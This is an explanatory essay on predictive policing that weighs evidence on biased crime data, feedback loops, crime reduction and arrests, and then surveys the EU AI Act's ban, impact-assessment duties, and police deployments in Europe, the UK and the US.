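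Unequal reporting can disadvantage different groups in different places. In Bogotá, low-reporting districts lost patrols that their level of crime would have justified. In the United States, a study cited by Akpinar and colleagues found that victims reported 44% of assaults between Black people, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. If such a pattern held across neighbourhoods, it would draw extra patrols towards Black areas. Research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) found that people are more willing to report crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. Police misconduct can therefore distort even records based on reports from the public.

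### The case for correcting the data

Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-founder of PredPol, urged police and vendors to try correcting biased data before anyone rejected it. He accepts that police bias is real but doubts that it always leads to heavier policing. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, he argues that officers who are biased against a group will treat the crimes its members report as minor and the crimes they are suspected of as serious. If a burglary is recorded as vandalism, it is left out of the burglary forecast, and the neighbourhood gets fewer patrols. Since police learn of most crimes from victims, he expects this downgrading to be the more common error.

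He also simulated about 620 crimes in one place and altered the records at random. Removing crimes made little difference to the algorithm's estimates, compared with their ordinary variation, until perhaps 20% were missing. Adding crimes became a concern above about 5%.

The simulation is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it spread the errors evenly. Brantingham concedes that this was unrealistic and that bias concentrated in clusters of crime might have quite different effects. Random variation tends to even out over time and across places, but a department that undercounts burglaries throughout one district makes the same error in every square there. Brantingham also notes that small errors can determine whether a location ranks twentieth, and gets a patrol, or twenty-first.

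Later work has made some progress on detection. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas and flags areas that differ markedly. An auditor can then investigate those areas, but the method does not estimate how much crime is missing or explain why. The 2024 under-reporting study treats crimes that victims never reported and crimes that police failed to record as one problem, because local forces almost never supply the information needed to separate them.

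Another approach leaves the records unchanged and constrains the algorithm's output. George Mohler, PredPol's other founder, built a version of the algorithm that accounts for how patrols are distributed across demographic groups, but it loses some accuracy. A city can use such a rule without knowing which records are false, but it must decide what a fair distribution of patrols would be. Nill Sánchez was therefore right that no available method repairs all three faults, though engineers can reduce some of the resulting harm.

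### Arrests under real predictions

The simulations do not show what happens when officers follow the predictions. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square. Either an algorithm or a crime analyst had chosen that day's boxes, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

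The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. About twice as many arrests occurred inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but so much more crime occurred there that arrests per crime were similar or lower. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly.

This is evidence against the claim that switching from analysts to an algorithm must make arrests more biased, but it does not show that the arrests were fair. If officers were already arresting Black and Latino residents out of proportion to their offending, an algorithm that maintained the disproportion would pass the test, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design was poorly suited to finding a feedback loop because algorithm days and analyst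 days alternated in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records could have affected both.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, compared places that received PredPol patrols with similar places that did not. In November 2019, a US jurisdiction of over a million people added burglary to the crimes behind its forecasts, which changed the forecast boxes shown to officers. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could estimate what happened when police stopped receiving them. Showing officers a box cut serious property and violent crime there by nearly 30%, but it also widened racial gaps in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violence fell with no comparable fall for Black people, and weaker evidence suggested that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose.

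Her results also suggest that the type of crime determines whether a feedback loop raises or lowers an area's ranking. Patrols that deter burglary leave fewer burglaries to record, which should lower the area's ranking and send officers elsewhere. Police mostly find traffic offences by being present, so more patrols should lead to more recorded offences. Reports of gunfire also rose in the active boxes, and this jurisdiction did use them in its forecasts, so avoiding arrest data had not removed the risk of a loop.

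In the most recent comparison, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Both predictive policing and traditional hot spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers where past crime was high, developed biased feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it could become worse in the long run. With all the city's crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's algorithm tended to send more officers to white neighbourhoods. The Oakland pattern therefore does not hold in every city, and abandoning the software would not end the bias if a department went back to hot spot maps of the same records.

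### Does it reduce crime?

The best-known evidence in favour comes from *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), in which Mohler, Short and colleagues report the trials they ran in Los Angeles and Kent. At average patrol levels in Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% when police patrolled boxes chosen by the algorithm and by 3.5% when the analysts chose them. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm had done better, and several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

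Independent trials have given mixed results. RAND evaluated a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no statistically significant fall in crime. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. This suggests that police can use forecasts to deter crime without arresting many people.

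The R Street Institute, an American think tank, rates predictive policing as promising but unproven. Its review cites a 2024 survey of 161 studies of place-based prediction, only six of which met the strongest standard of evidence. It also cites an analysis of about 23,600 predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Those predictions almost never matched a reported crime. Participants in the National Academies' 2025 workshop stressed that both the forecast and the police response have to be good. That makes the software's own contribution hard to measure. For instance, Jabri's 30% reduction is the effect of sending patrols to a high-risk place, and an analyst with a good map might have chosen many of the same places.

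## What have lawmakers and police forces done since the hearing?

In October 2021, twenty months after the hearing, the European Parliament opposed police use of AI to predict who will commit a crime. The AI Act of 2024 then banned only some of these predictions. It did not ban systems that predict where crime will happen, which police in several European countries still use.

### Parliament's resolution

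Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, drafted the LIBE committee's report on AI in criminal law. The committee backed it on 29 June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Paulic, in *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. On 6 October the full European Parliament adopted it as a resolution by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions. The resolution had no legal force, but Parliament was about to negotiate the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed that April.

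In *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), the European Parliament accepted that predictive policing can find patterns in data, but concluded that it cannot explain what causes crime or reliably predict what an individual will do. Parliament therefore opposed police use of AI to identify likely offenders from historical data, past behaviour, group membership or location. Location is listed there as a clue to who might offend, so it is unclear whether Parliament also meant to reject mapping where burglaries are likely.

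Much of Parliament's reasoning resembles Nill Sánchez's. It warned that the data behind predictive policing reflects "ongoing surveillance priorities", that biases in historical data tend to grow, and that feedback loops can reinforce errors. It also said that including instances of police racism in training data "will inevitably lead to racist bias" in the results, but Chicago's age-driven scores suggest that this claim is too strong.

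Parliament also wanted an independent authority to audit police AI regularly and record the results in public registers. It said police should buy only systems that outside auditors can inspect, and vendors should not be able to refuse inspection because their software is proprietary.

The committee listed the February 2020 hearing among its sources, but that doesn't show that Nill Sánchez's testimony changed the outcome. The paragraph on predictive policing cites other evidence, mainly from a committee trip to the United States that same month. Police in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told members they had phased out their programmes because the programmes were ineffective, discriminatory and impractical. Parliament added that the switch to community policing had reduced crime, but gave no figures.

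### The case for police AI

The strongest opposition came from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament. All but seven of its members voted against the resolution (Rogal, 2021, *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*). Parliament rejected the group's proposed amendment, which would have let police use predictive systems with "the utmost caution" and safeguards against bias.

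Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian EPP member, argued that organised crime, terrorism and child abuse had moved online and that police needed AI to keep up. In a speech quoted in Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police*, he said it was too easy to call for bans without considering the problems officers face. He wanted a strict legal framework instead.

Ylva Johansson, the EU's home affairs commissioner, called AI "a necessary tool" for law enforcement. As an example of what digital technology could do, she cited the quick arrest of suspects in the killing of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries. But those arrests came after the crime, so they provide little evidence about whether predicting crime is useful.

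Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, said that AI could help reduce prejudice in law enforcement and that governments should invest in it until it was good enough (Mangin, *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*). Nill Sánchez held nearly the opposite view, as she wanted to reform the justice system before trusting the software.

### What the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated evaluation of individual people. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

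An exception covers AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

Two examples from the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, show where the line falls:

- **A person score.** Police use AI to predict who will commit terrorist offences from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Commission considers this prohibited, because it judges people by their characteristics and not by anything they have done.
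- **A burglary map.** Police use AI to score areas of a city by their risk of burglary, based on past crime rates and street maps, and send patrols accordingly. This is allowed, because in principle it assesses no individual.

If the police add an area's burglary score to the profile of someone who lives there, the Commission treats the place-based system as person-based, and the ban may apply.

The exception covers cases such as a suspected armed robbery plot, where police already know that two people have discussed buying weapons in dark-web chat groups. Police can then use AI to combine location forecasts with records of the suspects' cars. The Commission also accepts that other information could take a system outside the ban if that information is "real, substantial and meaningful".

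In *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a report for Statewatch, Ferris and Lyall (2025) argue that the exception makes the ban meaningless because police can always say their software merely supports a human decision. Under the Commission's guidelines, that would not be enough, since the officer must already have facts linking the person to a crime. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

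A more serious problem for Nill Sánchez's argument is that the facts may themselves come from dirty data, such as reports of arrests based on planted evidence. Chicago's Strategic Subject List would have been a hard case for the same reason. People could be scored without being suspected of a particular crime, which suggests the ban would apply, but the police could have argued that arrests are facts about conduct. They could also have pointed out that the list predicted who would be shot as well as who would shoot, whereas Article 5(1)(d) covers only the risk of offending.

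The ban also does not apply to systems used only for national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. It covers only AI, and Ferris and Lyall note that most of the data-based systems European police use rely on classic statistical methods. Some person-based scores may therefore fall outside the ban because the software that produces them is too simple to count as AI.

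### Impact assessments in the AI Act

Person-based systems that the ban doesn't cover generally count as "high-risk", so other duties apply. Under Article 27, as enacted in 2024, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most high-risk systems. The body has to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this may affect, what harm the system could do, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

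This resembles the self-assessment that Nill Sánchez wanted, but Parliament's 2021 resolution was closer to her proposal as a whole.

| Part of the assessment | Nill Sánchez, 2020 | Parliament's resolution, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Effects on fairness, justice and bias | Risks to fundamental rights, with safeguards | Risks to fundamental rights, with plans for oversight and complaints |
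| External review | Required | Regular audits by an independent authority | The agency notifies a regulator of the results; no review by outside researchers |
| Public notice and comment | Required | Active role for civil society; publication before use as far as possible | No public comment; police register systems in a non-public part of an EU database |
| Means of challenge | Stronger procedures | Accessible complaints and court action | Complaint to a regulator, which Ferris and Lyall say need not offer a remedy |

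The largest gap concerns place-based systems. The Act's list of high-risk police uses focuses on individuals, such as their risk of offending or becoming a victim. A map that predicts where burglaries will happen without assessing individuals therefore probably needs no assessment under Article 27. Nill Sánchez wanted agencies to assess any predictive policing tool, and most of the evidence on feedback loops concerns software that ranks places.

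Article 10 of the Act comes closer to her main concern by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases. These checks could expose unequal enforcement, though probably not false arrest reports.

None of these high-risk duties applies to police yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The official reason, given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was to have the necessary technical standards and support in place first. Systems already on the market also have a grace period, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment clarified its scope. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply.

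Enforcement of the ban has been slow too. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no regulator had announced any action over a prohibited practice.

Governments have sometimes acted without relying on the EU ban. The Dutch justice ministry told the country's probation service to adjust or stop using OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The service had been using it about 44,000 times a year. An investigation had found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The European Commission had cited OxRec in its guidelines on the ban as an example of the opportunities such systems offer.

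### Police forces in Europe

Ferris and Lyall combine research from 2023 and 2024 on Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Statewatch campaigns for a ban on predictive policing, and its partners in the four countries also concluded that it should be banned. They relied on interviews, public documents and freedom of information requests, many of which the authorities refused or ignored. Ferris and Lyall's report is therefore more useful as a record of what police have bought and how they use it than as a measure of the harm.

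The researchers found at least nine systems for forecasting crime hot spots. In Spain, the national police's patrol software grouped Madrid's residents by nationality and calculated how much patrol time each group should receive. Unlike dirty data, this fault would remain even if every crime record were corrected, because the designers chose nationality as an input.

In France, the gendarmerie's PAVED system forecast car thefts and burglaries using variables that included nationality, immigration and household income. One source told researchers that police used its hot spots to persuade prosecutors to authorise identity and vehicle checks there. A forecast could therefore widen police powers as well as direct patrols. The gendarmerie has since stopped using PAVED and PredVol, a related system for car theft.

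Police in Berlin can likewise check people's identity without concrete suspicion in areas they classify, partly using crime statistics, as affected by crime. Residents near Görlitzer Park said these checks almost exclusively affected Black people and other minorities. The researchers had no figures comparing stops before and after the classification, so they could not tell whether the classification made profiling worse or gave a legal justification for profiling that was already happening.

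Other German police forces have adopted software that gathers records about individuals. Three of the sixteen states use systems from Palantir, the company that supplied New Orleans. Police in Hesse ran about 14,000 searches a year on their system and classed about 12,000 of them as preventive. After a legal challenge, judges limited the data police could use and the kinds of analysis they could run.

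In Belgium, a federal project called i-Police is meant to combine police databases with video footage and social media. The head of the country's police data watchdog has raised concerns about the project's use of unverified police reports, including some about people who have never been charged.

Police have mainly defended predictive policing on grounds of efficiency. The data scientist who designed PredVol said that French patrols were not going where car thefts happened and that forecasts could help. Berlin's police said that classifying an area deterred offenders and increased people's "sense of security". But in June 2020, four months after the hearing, Belgium's interior minister conceded a central point of the testimony, saying that "police statistics are first and foremost a reflection of police activity."

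Statewatch concluded that European police are increasingly adopting predictive and profiling systems, according to Wahl (2025), in *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems*. However, the number of German states with hot spot software fell from six in 2018 to three. Spain's national police stopped using VeriPol, which flagged supposedly false crime reports, and the interior ministry said the system lacked validity in court. In Italy, the company behind a system called Delia went into liquidation and blamed uncertainty over the AI Act. This suggests that the Act can discourage some products without enforcement, although a failing company has reasons to blame regulation.

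The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the Act does not cover its police when they operate at home. Ferris and Lyall cite Amnesty International research that found 32 of 46 UK forces had used software to forecast where crime would happen. In London, the areas flagged for serious violence closely matched those with larger populations of deprived Black and Asian residents. Biased forecasting could explain that pattern, but so could higher rates of violence in deprived areas, and comparing maps cannot separate the two explanations.

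British prison staff also use algorithms to score the risk of reoffending. They profile more than 1,300 people a day, according to Statewatch figures reported in *Civil Rights Organisations Criticise Predictive Policing Projects* (Wahl, 2025). The government planned to replace the system with new digital tools in 2026.

### The United States

American restrictions have mostly been local. Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on their budget. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, banned predictive policing two months later, and Oakland did so in January 2021. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica that year and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company that already owned Geolitica's rival HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired some of its technology.

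Predictive policing continued after PredPol ended. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes how, in 2026, police departments across the country were adopting AI to draft reports and analyse evidence faster than governments were writing rules for it. In September, the news site 404 Media revealed, in a report quoted in Techdirt's *Predictive policing*, that the US Border Patrol runs predictive units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass leads to local police, who then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. Because these predictions draw on bank records, cleaning up police data would not be enough to make them safe.
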